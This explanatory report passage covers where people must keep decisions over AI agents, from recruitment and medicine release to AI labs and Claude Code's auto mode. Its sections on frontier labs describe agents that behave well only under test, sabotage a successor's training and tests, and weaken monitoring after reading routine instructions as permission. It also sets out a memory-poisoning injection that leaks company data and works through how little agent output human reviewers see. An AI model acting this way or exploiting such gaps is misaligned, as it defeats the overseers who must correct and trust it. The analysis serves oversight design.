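In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, described by Turki, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the Digital Omnibus to these cases. They conclude that Uber would have been in a stronger position, because it could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers even if a person could have made the decisions. Employers could also resist a worker's request for personal data by arguing that the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute.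 The study comes from the unions' side and tests a proposal that is still under negotiation. For drivers, the Platform Work Directive limits the possible damage, because it requires a person to make any decision to close an account, however Article 22 changes. Job applicants and office workers have no equivalent EU rule.

### X0PA and the candidates nobody sees

X0PA, which sells AI recruitment software, is one of IMDA's case studies. Its agents score and rank candidates, and people must approve the results at key stages such as shortlisting and final selection. Recruiters see each matching score and the reasons for the ranking. They can override a recommendation and give feedback, which X0PA can use to refine the system.

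X0PA also trains recruiters to recognise where the agents tend to go wrong. An agent may misinterpret an unusual career path, or be less confident about a candidate with little structured data. One that conducts interviews may miss communication style or the finer points of a specialist field. This is sensible design, but IMDA gives no figures on how often recruiters overrule the agents or how often they are right to.

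Whether a person has decided about a candidate depends largely on whether the recruiter sees the application at the shortlisting stage. Suppose the medicines maker uses a system to rank its 400 applications, and the recruiter opens only the top 40 and approves a shortlist from them. The recruiter has decided about those 40 candidates, but the other 360 were rejected on their ranking alone. Their treatment would be difficult to distinguish from the GDPR preamble's example of recruiting without human intervention.

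The system's known weaknesses matter most for those 360 people. A candidate with an unusual career is more likely to get an unreliable score, and if the score is too low, the recruiter who has learnt to spot this problem never sees the application. Recruiters correct the scores of people who ranked too high because they meet them, but the system gets little feedback about anyone it ranked too low.

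Reading all 400 applications for five minutes each would take about 33 hours and cost €2,000. A cheaper option is to send a person every application that the agent is unsure about, whatever its score. The company can also check a random sample of the rejections. If 18 of the 360 rejected applicants deserved an interview, a sample of 40 has about an 89% chance of including at least one. That is a good way to discover a faulty filter, but on average it finds only two of the 18.

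Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the EU's data protection authorities have chosen automated decisions in recruitment for their joint enforcement action in 2027. It also raises the question of who is really deciding when a recruiter can reject a candidate with a single click and seldom has grounds to question the software.

### Whether people decide better

All these rules assume that a person improves the decision, or at least makes it more acceptable. There is good evidence that people often judge other people badly. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with names common among white Americans received 50% more callbacks than similar ones with names common among Black Americans.

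Letting people overrule software can also make results worse. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. They reported in 2018 that managers who more often went against the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. This complicates the case for laws that require a person to have the authority to overrule software, although the managers may have valued something other than how long employees stay.

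In a 2018 study of New York City decisions on whether to jail defendants before trial, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that using an algorithm could reduce the number of people jailed by about 42% without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities. They based the estimate on a simulation of past cases, and judges might have ignored the algorithm or used it differently in practice.

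In a more recent experiment, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) followed 70,000 applicants for real customer service jobs in the Philippines, who were interviewed by either a human or an AI voice agent. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, and 17% more of the applicants were still employed after a month. Because human recruiters made the final decision in both groups, the result supports letting an agent gather information about candidates more than letting it choose among them.

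Software can discriminate too. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan found in 2024 that three language models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests that matched CVs to jobs. Newer models may do better, but an employer would have to test its own system to know.

A faulty program also repeats its error in far more cases than any official could handle. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme calculated welfare debts by spreading people's annual income evenly across the year, which gave wrong results for anyone with irregular work. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

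The argument from dignity is that an employee facing dismissal deserves to deal with someone who can listen and change their mind, even if software would be right more often. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* connects Article 22 with the idea behind this argument, that nobody should become the mere object of a machine's decision. Leaving dismissals to a person is a small burden, because a company that dismisses five people a year saves almost nothing by automating the decision.

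Dignity is a weaker reason for putting a person at every stage of recruitment. A rejection that a recruiter clicks through in 27 seconds is not much more respectful than one made by software. Candidates may not want a human at every step. When Jabarian and Henkel gave some applicants a choice of interviewer, 78% chose the AI.

The right to contest a decision has a firmer basis, because it can also correct errors. The person concerned may know that a gap in a CV was parental leave, or that someone else was using a driver's account, and improving the software's average accuracy would not add that fact to the file. To use the right, people need to know that software rejected them and why, and somebody must have the power to reverse the result.

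The medicines maker could tell all 360 rejected applicants the main reason for their rejection and offer them a second review by someone who has not seen the score. If one in ten accepted, the reviews would take three hours and cost €180. They would still miss applicants who assume the software was right about them, so the company would also need the random sample.

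## Safety and regulatory decisions, including those inside AI companies

A company cannot choose its own threshold for a decision when the law specifies who must make it. Under the MAS draft, each bank would rate its own uses of AI, but the medicines maker cannot sell a batch until its Qualified Person has certified it, however the company rates its AI. Such laws generally require the person to have specific knowledge, put their name to the decision, and face consequences for getting it wrong.

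### Releasing a batch of medicine

The EU's 2001 medicines directive requires every manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person permanently at its disposal. The role normally requires a university course of at least four years in pharmacy, chemistry, medicine, biology or a related science, and two years of practical experience in testing medicines at an authorised manufacturer. Under the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the person should also know in detail the production steps they take responsibility for.

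Before a batch of medicine goes on sale, the Qualified Person certifies in a register that its manufacture and testing complied with the law and with the regulator's permission to sell the medicine. The register must stay available to inspectors for at least five years. Qualified Persons may rely on the laboratory's results instead of repeating every test, but they remain responsible for the certification. Member states can suspend a Qualified Person who faces proceedings for neglecting these duties, and national law may add other penalties.

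Annex 11 of the GMP guidelines, which covers computer systems, says that release software should allow only Qualified Persons to certify a batch, using an electronic signature. The medicines maker must therefore not give the agent's account this permission, but it can let the agent quarantine a batch. If the agent finds a storage temperature of 25°C in a vaccine's record, holding the batch until somebody investigates usually does little harm.

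### The draft rules on AI in medicines manufacturing

The rules are less settled on how much of the batch paperwork the agent may do. European regulators have drafted a new Annex 22 on AI for uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The draft accepts models that do not learn while in use and always give the same output for the same input. It says generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". The medicines maker's agent runs on a language model, so under the draft it could not decide whether a temperature reading matters, but it could remind staff about missing signatures. Even in non-critical work, qualified people would be responsible for checking that its output is suitable.

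The consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. According to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the text was still a draft on 4 November 2026. Scilife, a software vendor, reports that the regulators plan to give the European Commission a final text by the end of the year, which would still need to be adopted. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* also covered a revision of Annex 11, so the rule on electronic signatures could change too.

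The ban on language models may not last. ISPE, an industry body for pharmaceutical engineers, asked regulators to allow generative and adaptive models in critical uses if companies evaluate them rigorously. The consultation suggested support for allowing such models, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) then held a workshop on the annex in June and July 2026. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency is reassessing the ban.

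The draft also lets a company test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The company must then monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any other manual process, and keep records. Depending on the risk, the person may have to check every output.

Reviewers who check every output can still miss a pattern. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes in Pharmaceutical Online a client whose AI tool rated the risk of deviations, which are departures from the approved process. The quality team approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. But the developers had trained the tool on data from a sterile manufacturing site. At a packaging site, where the deviation reports lacked words such as "sterile", it rated every deviation medium or low, although some should have been high. Reviewers found the error only when they compared several months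 of ratings by site. A Qualified Person who sees one batch at a time would probably have missed it too, so the medicines maker needs to check individual outputs and also compare them over time and across sites.

### Running a nuclear reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the individuals who control power reactors. Only licensed operators and supervised trainees may handle the controls that directly affect a reactor's power. Applicants must pass a medical examination, a written examination and an operating test for the particular plant. A licence lasts six years, and holders retake the operating test every year. To keep a licence active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter. These were the requirements in 2025, and they may change because a presidential order that year told the commission to overhaul its rules.

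The rules for nuclear reactors ensure that an identifiable person is in charge, but operators do not sign for every movement of a control. While the reactor is running, a licensed operator must be at the controls and a senior operator must be in the control room. The commission can suspend or revoke their licences, and a wilful violation can be a crime. Operators also face personal risk because they work next to the reactor.

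In an emergency, plant staff may depart from the licence conditions if they must act immediately to protect the public and no permitted action would clearly be enough. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure first. The commission gave this decision to a qualified person already in the building rather than requiring a call to headquarters.

### Refusing medical treatment

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health plans and insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the specific clinical issue may make those decisions, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

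A written refusal sent to the treating clinician must give the name and telephone number of the professional responsible for it. That professional could lose their licence, but the law's own penalties are for the health plan.

A licensed doctor can sign a decision without considering the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Nobody can consider a patient's history in that time, so a health plan that worked this way would violate SB 1120 even with a doctor's signature on each refusal.

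### Stopping at once and asking before restarting

In each of these fields, the law restricts one decision more than its opposite. Only a Qualified Person may release a batch of medicine, but holding it back does not require one. Only a clinician may refuse to approve treatment, while an older provision of California law lets other staff approve it. A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down without human approval.

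The break-even rule can explain this once it includes the harm that happens while everyone waits for an answer. Suppose an alarm is genuine with probability *q*. Waiting for approval causes extra harm *H* if the alarm is genuine, and stopping costs *S* if it is false. The process should stop at once when

*q · H* > (1 − *q*) · *S*,

which means when *q* is above *S*/(*S* + *H*).

The medicines maker fills 200 vials a minute, each worth €10. An alarm warns that the air pressure that keeps germs out of the filling area has dropped, and the supervisor takes 20 minutes to respond. By then, the line has filled another 4,000 vials, worth €40,000. An unnecessary stop costs €500. The line should therefore stop itself if the alarm has more than a 1.25% chance of being genuine, even though most stops might then be false alarms.

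Restarting, by contrast, should wait for the supervisor. Another 20-minute wait costs €500 in lost production and €20 for the supervisor's time. If there is a 5% chance that the fault is still there, a restart could ruin a batch worth €400,000, and a supervisor who catches 80% of such faults prevents an expected loss of €16,000. Counting the possible harm to patients would strengthen both conclusions.

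An agent may always move a process towards a state that the company has tested and found safe, but it must report doing so. It needs a named person's approval to leave that state, or to weaken anything that detects danger or enforces a stop.

| Action (invented example) | May the agent do it alone? |
|---|---|
| Put a suspect batch in quarantine | Yes |
| Release the batch | No, the Qualified Person decides |
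| Stop the filling line after an alarm | Yes, though a simple automatic switch is more reliable |
| Restart the line | No, the production supervisor decides |
| Mute the alarm or raise its limit | No, the head of quality decides |

The rule also limits the damage if the agent is badly mistaken or an attacker takes control of it. With these permissions, the agent could waste a day's production, but it couldn't run the line with the alarm off.

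When instruments in a US reactor detect a dangerous condition, the protection system inserts control rods that stop the chain reaction. The applicable engineering standard requires this action to run to completion, and then requires a deliberate action by operators to return the safety systems to normal.

The restart decision is useful only if somebody finds out why the process stopped. In February 1983, operators at the Salem plant in New Jersey shut down a reactor by hand, did not notice that its automatic shutdown had failed, and restarted it. Three days later the automatic system failed again, and they had to shut the reactor down by hand. The regulator then asked plants to review every unplanned shutdown systematically before restarting.

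Qualified people can also be wrong about switching off a safeguard. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency cooling pumps started automatically, but the operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the flow, and part of the core melted. Requiring approval gives the company a chance to prevent such an error, provided the approver has accurate information.

### When stopping does harm

The one-sided rule assumes that the company knows which state is safe. If the agent switches off a cold store because of a false smoke reading, it may spoil €400,000 of vaccine. With *S* at €400,000 and *H* still at €40,000, the alarm would need a 91% chance of being genuine to justify an automatic stop. Quarantining a batch can also harm patients when it is the only supply of a medicine they need this week.

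Stopping one process may also depend on keeping another going. Just after shutdown, a nuclear reactor's fuel still gives off around 6% of the heat it produced at full power, so cooling has to continue. An automatic safety action can also be dangerous. On Boeing's 737 MAX, software designed to stop the aircraft from pitching up too far repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty sensor readings. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, in which the pilots' best chance was to switch it off.

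Inaction can also be unsafe in medicine. An insurer that sends every request to a physician may keep a patient waiting for treatment, which is why California sets deadlines of 72 hours for urgent requests and five working days for most others.

The company therefore has to choose the safe state for each process in advance. The safe state is a full stop for the filling line and continued cooling for the cold store. So the agent may switch the cold store to its backup unit on its own, but it needs approval to turn both units off.

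### What AI companies hand over to agents

AI developers also delegate to agents, including much of the work of building the next AI models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) calls this process "Handoff". The report was written for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. It divides the work into execution (such as writing code and running experiments), review (checking what agents do) and decision-making (choosing research directions and authorising consequential steps).

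Execution is the part of the work that has shifted most to AI agents. By November 2026, Claude models were writing more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude also "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into categories. Claude then studied how staff and agents carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded it on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest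 level, "leads", the agent does most of the task from a general request, while people supervise, correct its course and approve the output. None of the measured work reached the top level.

The rise from February is striking, but the 26% figure has limits. One version of Claude graded work done by other versions, which has some of the weaknesses of an agent rating its own actions. Pistillo and colleagues point out that an average can also hide a line of research in which agents lead every task. People still approve the output at this level, so the figure doesn't show that companies increasingly hand important decisions, such as safety assessments and deployment, to agents, although the report's summary cites it as a sign of this. Later, the report calls decision-making the least advanced of the three parts and says that consequential go-ahead decisions remain under human control.

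### How little of the work people review

Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review less than 0.01% of what agents do inside these companies, a figure neither company published. OpenAI's March 2026 reporting implies that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' runs went to people for review.

On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week. That is one to two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. About 50 of the flagged transcripts go to people, or at most one in every million transcripts on the platform.

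These figures cover dedicated safety review and leave out engineers who read an agent's code as part of their ordinary work. Anthropic also has a system that checks agents' actions before they happen. IT之家 reports that the system blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August, or more than 20,000.

Even so, catching sabotage depends almost entirely on the monitoring software. Suppose one in a million transcripts contains sabotage, which makes 75 in a week with 75 million transcripts. Reviewers who read fifty transcripts chosen at random would almost certainly see none of these. If the software ranked all 75 at the top, the reviewers would still leave 25 unread. Pistillo and colleagues add that monitors may share blind spots with the agents they check, and that nobody has published a test of the human reviewers who work with the monitors. They propose seeded-flaw tests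 of these reviewers.

### Decisions to keep for people

The report suggests that companies disclose which decisions they reserve for human authorisation. Its examples include:

- starting a costly training run or scaling up an experiment
- deploying a model inside the company or releasing it to the public
- weakening oversight of agents
- choosing a saved version of a model as the basis for further development
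- approving, delaying or pausing development or deployment after a risk assessment
- retiring or replacing a model
- shutting down agents or training runs.

Most safety and regulatory decisions fit the one-sided rule. Deploying a model makes it harder to contain, and weakening oversight makes later mistakes harder to find. An agent that could authorise either might release a dangerous successor with too few safeguards.

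Reserving shutdowns for people conflicts with the rule, but an agent that could shut down others might stop the one that monitors it or end a safety experiment. People can be slow, though. In an incident OpenAI disclosed, the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A large incident could also overwhelm the reviewers. At 50 transcripts a week, they would take almost two years to clear 5,000 flags, although a company would surely find more reviewers in an emergency.

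A monitor that other agents cannot control should pause a suspicious run immediately, and a person should decide whether to resume or end it. Pausing the whole run is safer than blocking one action, because the agent may keep looking for a way around the block. Only a person should be able to pause the monitor.

### What companies have committed to

Senior people at Anthropic and OpenAI still take the largest decisions. Pistillo and colleagues list chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and the "Responsible Scaling Officers" who oversee a company's safety policy. Outsiders can see from this who decides now, but it doesn't commit the companies to keeping those decisions with people as agents improve.

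In a securities filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was considering "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more of its research, but it did not name the decisions. It also wrote that it might soon meet its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The policy page that Anthropic updated on 2 December still listed version 3.4, in effect since July, as the current one, so the company had not yet made such review a rule of that policy.

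Two days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Recursive self-improvement means AI systems that design and build their own successors. Kaplan's position gives the statement weight, but it does not specify which actions need a signature.

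Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that each company set limits on its models' capability and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One measure would be pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but notes that this one leaves out what a model learns in the second stage, when developers train it to solve problems and write code. Such a limit would apply to a company's next model rather than an agent's next action, so the company would still need a list of decisions reserved for named people.

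### The case for handing over more

The companies' main argument is speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this overstates the productivity gain. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review is already the bottleneck.

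The reasoning follows Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If waiting for people takes up a share *h* of the total time, and the rest of the work becomes *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*).

Anthropic has reported that about 80% of the time in Claude sessions is spent waiting for human input (*h* = 0.8). An infinitely fast agent would therefore make a session only 1.25 times faster, while removing the wait would make it five times faster.

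That is a strong reason to let agents take more small steps alone, but a much weaker reason to let them authorise a deployment. Much of the waiting is probably for ordinary instructions, and an engineer may be running other sessions in the meantime. Suppose a new model takes 15 weeks of work, and people then take one week to decide whether to deploy it. The decision takes up 6% of the schedule. If agents cut the work to three weeks, it takes up 25%. The delay is still modest, but its share of the schedule grows as everything else gets faster, so the pressure to delegate will grow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's October filing as a claim that its business will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

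Anthropic also has evidence that agents can do good research. In one project, two researchers spent a week studying how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and closed 23% of a measured performance gap. A group of agents closed 97% of it after 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

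In a second test, of judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour and asked models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which knew how each session had turned out, preferred the April 2026 model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The test used only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so it can't show that the model has better judgement overall.

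### Misalignment that nobody detects

Pistillo and colleagues reply that a company may unknowingly be handing decisions to a misaligned agent, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. No company can yet guarantee that its agents are aligned. Models increasingly detect tests and change their behaviour in response. In one case, standard tests failed to distinguish ordinary models from "Hacker-Opus", a model that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

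An agent that builds AI models has unusual opportunities to do damage. It could interfere with a successor's training, then sabotage the tests meant to reveal the problem. If the company used that successor to build the next model, the fault could persist as the models became more capable. The report calls this a "misalignment cycle".

This argument also weakens the case for raising an agent's limit after a clean record. An agent that behaves well only when it expects a check could handle 3,000 cases correctly and still be unsafe, so more clean cases from the same kind of test would add little evidence that it is safe.

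The likelihood of such a cycle is uncertain. The report gives no probability beyond "a significant chance", and its evidence is stronger for the separate steps than for the whole chain. Apollo also tests monitoring systems for Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has an interest in more outside checks. Still, companies have reason to reserve a few rare decisions for people even if they doubt the cycle is likely, because the delay is small compared with the possible harm.

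Outsiders would struggle to check whether a company keeps to such limits. The nonprofit evaluator METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may justify withholding research results, but a list of the decisions that people must make would do little to help rivals.

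## Stopping an action and sending it to a person

A delegation matrix has no effect on an agent until software enforces it. That software has to sit between the agent and its tools and check every payment, signature or email before it takes effect.

### One contract, step by step

Suppose the medicines maker's agent has negotiated a three-year contract for cartons at €20,000 a year, on the supplier's own terms. It asks the signing tool to sign, and describes the contract as a €20,000 packaging order. The checking software runs roughly this procedure:

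```
handle(action, credential):
    agent = registry.check(credential)
    if agent is unknown or its authority has expired:
        record the attempt and REFUSE

    principal = person or department the agent is acting for
    facts     = amount, supplier and terms, from company records
    rows      = matrix.lookup(agent, principal, facts)

    if no row matches, or a row forbids the action:
        decision = REFUSE
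    else if no row names an approver:
        decision = ALLOW
    else:
        answers  = ask every approver named, with a deadline
        decision = ALLOW if all approve in time, otherwise REFUSE

    record agent, principal, action, facts, rows, answers, decision
    if decision is ALLOW: execute exactly this action
```

The registry, the company's list of its agents, shows that this agent's authority is still valid and that the agent is acting for its principal, the purchasing department. The software then takes the facts from the contract file, not from the agent's description. The contract commits the company to €20,000 a year for three years, or €60,000 in total, and its text does not match any form the legal department has approved.

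Two rows of the matrix therefore apply. The amount exceeds the purchasing manager's €50,000 limit, so the finance director must approve it, and the head of legal must approve the terms. If the software had relied on the agent's description, the contract would have gone only to the purchasing manager.

The software holds the signature until both have answered, while the agent does other work. If both approve, it must sign the same text that they read. It can check this with a digital fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if anyone alters a word. If the supplier sends a new version with a longer renewal period, the fingerprint no longer matches and the procedure starts again.

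The software writes its record before it carries out the action. If it signed a contract first and then crashed, the company would have no evidence of who had approved the contract. It also records refusals, because the security team would want to know about ten failed attempts in one night to change a supplier's bank account.

An order for €900 of gloves goes through the same steps in a fraction of a second, because the matching row in the matrix lists no approver. The software refuses any action that matches no row, because otherwise the agent could do anything that whoever wrote the matrix had forgotten to list.

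### Why the limit belongs outside the model

An easier method is to write "ask the finance director before signing anything over €50,000" in the agent's instructions. A language model will usually comply, but the instruction is only part of the text it works from, which also includes suppliers' emails, web pages and its own notes.

IMDA's warning that an agent may "forget" such instructions comes from *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), its guidance on an open-source agent that people control through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. The guidance recommends approval workflows and permission gates for high-stakes actions, as does the *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* from CSA, Singapore's cybersecurity agency.

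Agents on long tasks can forget a limit they were given, because they often summarize earlier text to make room for more and the summary may leave the limit out.

An attacker can also plant instructions in the agent's stored memory. IMDA describes an attack that uses two instructions, each of which looks harmless. The first tells the agent to gather all relevant data in one place when it prepares a financial report, and the second tells it to copy any such collection to an external backup. When the agent prepares its next report, it sends the company's data to the attacker. An attacker could get around a spending limit in a similar way, with one note saying that renewals do not count as new contracts and another saying that the carton contract is a renewal.

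Misreadings can happen without an attacker. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its monitoring.

A check outside the model works no matter how the model interprets its instructions, as long as the agent cannot change the check. IMDA therefore recommends that a separate layer, which the agent cannot access or modify, control the emergency stop, outgoing connections and logs. The medicines maker should protect the matrix in the same way. If the agent could edit the matrix, it might raise its own limit to €60,000, and the software would then allow the contract while working as designed.

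The agent must also be unable to bypass the check. If it knows the password to the company's bank account, it can log in directly. Under IMDA's recommended design, the agent never holds real passwords. It sends each request with a placeholder, and an intermediary replaces the placeholder with a short-lived credential from a secure store.

Even a well-designed check can fail because of a wrong setting elsewhere in the system, so IMDA advises companies to test by attempting forbidden actions. They should also test what the agent does when a person says no. The medicines maker could submit a contract for €50,001, use an expired credential and refuse a request, then check the signing tool rather than the agent's report to see what happened.

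Fixed rules cannot capture some risks, such as an email that might accept a supplier's offer. For these, IMDA's framework allows checks by another AI model, which is more flexible than fixed rules but can make its own mistakes.

### Whose authority the agent is using

If the agent logs in as the purchasing manager, it will have all the manager's access, and the records will show the manager's name on everything it does. By default, OpenClaw has the same privileges as whoever installed it, so it can open any file that person can.

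IMDA recommends that each agent have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and that a central system issue and track these identities. Goh (2026), in *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief*, reports that MAS plans a common "know your agent" protocol so that banks can check the identity and authority of their customers' agents.

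An agent's authority should be limited to a defined task, expire and not be transferable. IMDA adds, as a rule of thumb, that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they hold. The purchasing manager, whose own limit is €50,000, cannot authorise the agent to sign for €60,000 or let it open personnel files that the manager is not allowed to see.

The same principle applies when somebody asks the agent to do something. Suppose a warehouse clerk who may spend €500 asks for shelving that costs €2,000. The agent's own limit is €2,500, so it could place the order, and the clerk would have spent four times the permitted amount. The software should apply the lower limit,

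min(€500, €2,500) = €500,

and escalate the order. When the agent reorders filters on its regular schedule, it acts for the purchasing department and the €2,500 limit applies. The record therefore has to show on whose behalf the agent was acting each time.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company and one of IMDA's case studies, gives its payroll agent new authority every month. Before each run, the human resources director signs a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the rates for compulsory contributions, the caps on expenses and the largest total transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow.

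With a monthly credential, someone who hijacks the agent between payrolls has no valid authority to use. The credential offers less protection during a run, because the maximum transfer is total base salary plus a margin. If salaries total €1.2 million and the margin is 5%, a false payment of €50,000 could fit within that maximum.

Permissions also have to change when staff change. If the purchasing manager leaves, the software should cancel every permission that depended on the manager's authority. Many existing systems would find this difficult to support. IMDA notes that they are typically built for fixed permissions and one individual per login, and do not easily handle agents that serve several people or create further agents.

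### When one agent commissions another

Suppose the purchasing agent commissions a search agent to find cheaper cartons and order samples. Authority is not transferable, so the purchasing agent cannot hand over its own credential. The search agent needs its own identity and a new permission. That permission cannot be broader or last longer than the purchasing agent's.

If a purchasing agent may spend €2,500 until Friday, it can let a search agent spend €300 until Wednesday, but it can't let the search agent spend €5,000 or continue spending until the following Monday. The €300 should be deducted from the purchasing agent's allowance. Otherwise, the purchasing agent could multiply its limit by commissioning more agents.

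Along a chain of delegation, the effective limit is the smallest one in the chain:

*L* = min(*L*₀, *L*₁, …, *L*ₙ),

where *L*₀ is the limit of the person at the start and the others are those of the agents. Suppose an office-equipment agent has its own limit of €10,000. When it works for the purchasing agent, it may still spend only €2,500. Otherwise an agent could get around its limit by asking a more powerful one for help. An order above €2,500 must go to a human approver, because the purchasing agent cannot approve something it may not do itself.

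Limits on amounts do not show whether anyone wanted the task done. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when one agent delegates a task to another, the instruction looks like a user's request to the second agent, so every task appears authorised. Anthropic's software therefore checks the task at the handover, while it can still compare the task with the user's request.

It checks again when the work comes back, because the commissioned agent may have read a web page containing hidden instructions. If it finds a problem, it attaches a warning to the results but does not discard them. Keeping the results is reasonable for a list of carton suppliers, but the medicines maker should not pay anyone on it until somebody has investigated the warning.

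### SAFR, a checkpoint for financial agents

In July 2026 MAS and a group of financial and technology companies published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, names HSBC, J.P. Morgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa among the eight industry members that helped write it. "Runtime" is the moment when an agent tries to act, after pre-deployment testing. According to Fintech News Singapore, the framework is for agents that start payments or approve credit themselves, not those that only make recommendations.

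SAFR is not a supervisory requirement. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a prediction of future guidance. Charltons Quantum's *MAS and Industry Publish SAFR White Paper Setting Runtime Safeguards* still advises firms to expect inspectors to ask about it, because earlier MAS frameworks started as voluntary and later shaped supervision.

Before it acts, the agent submits a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components that process it:

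- *Agent identity* matches the proposed action to a registered agent before any other check.
- The *controls repository* holds the rules, which come from regulation, company policy, product terms and customers' own instructions.
- The *disposition engine* compares the action with those rules and chooses to deny it, escalate it, execute it automatically or observe it.
- The *audit log* keeps a record of every decision that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

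"Observe" presumably means that the action goes ahead under closer watch. According to Boksic, the choice depends on reversibility, financial materiality, the severity of the effect on customers, regulatory sensitivity, and novelty. For example, a bank might let its agent move €2 million between the bank's own accounts every evening but escalate a €5,000 payment to a new recipient. Some checks are exact, such as whether a payment would exceed a limit, but others, such as whether the evidence is good enough, are often a matter of probability.

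The log stores the envelope, the agent's mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and the reasons for it. It also records how long each stage took, which can show where requests are delayed.

The weak point is that the agent fills in the envelope. Boksic reports that the SAFR paper acknowledges that an attacker who has hijacked an agent could make it submit a false but consistent account. He suggests comparing the envelope with an independent record of the agent's network traffic. Treblle, which published the article, sells such records, but the suggestion is sound. The medicines maker applies the same principle by taking the amount from the contract file.

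MAS reports that firms have applied SAFR to making treasury payments, reviewing clients' documents and drafting client materials, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). Outside Singapore, a global financial watchdog called on firms in October 2026 to set clear, risk-based triggers for human approval, as reported in The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

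### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its users to approve commands one by one. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that an automated check would replace most of these requests for individual and team subscribers. Anthropic said that in its tests, the check caught more dangerous commands than people did.

Auto mode applies fixed rules first. It allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and actions that the user's own rules permit. It ignores very broad user rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because a program can do almost anything. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, since the user can review them in the project's version history.

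Everything else goes to a classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether to block the action. A quick filter first gives a yes-or-no answer and blocks when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model reconsiders it more carefully. In an early test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

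The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results from its tools. Anthropic withheld these so that neither an agent's persuasive explanation nor text from a hostile web page could lead the classifier to a bad decision. As a result, it lacks some useful context. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

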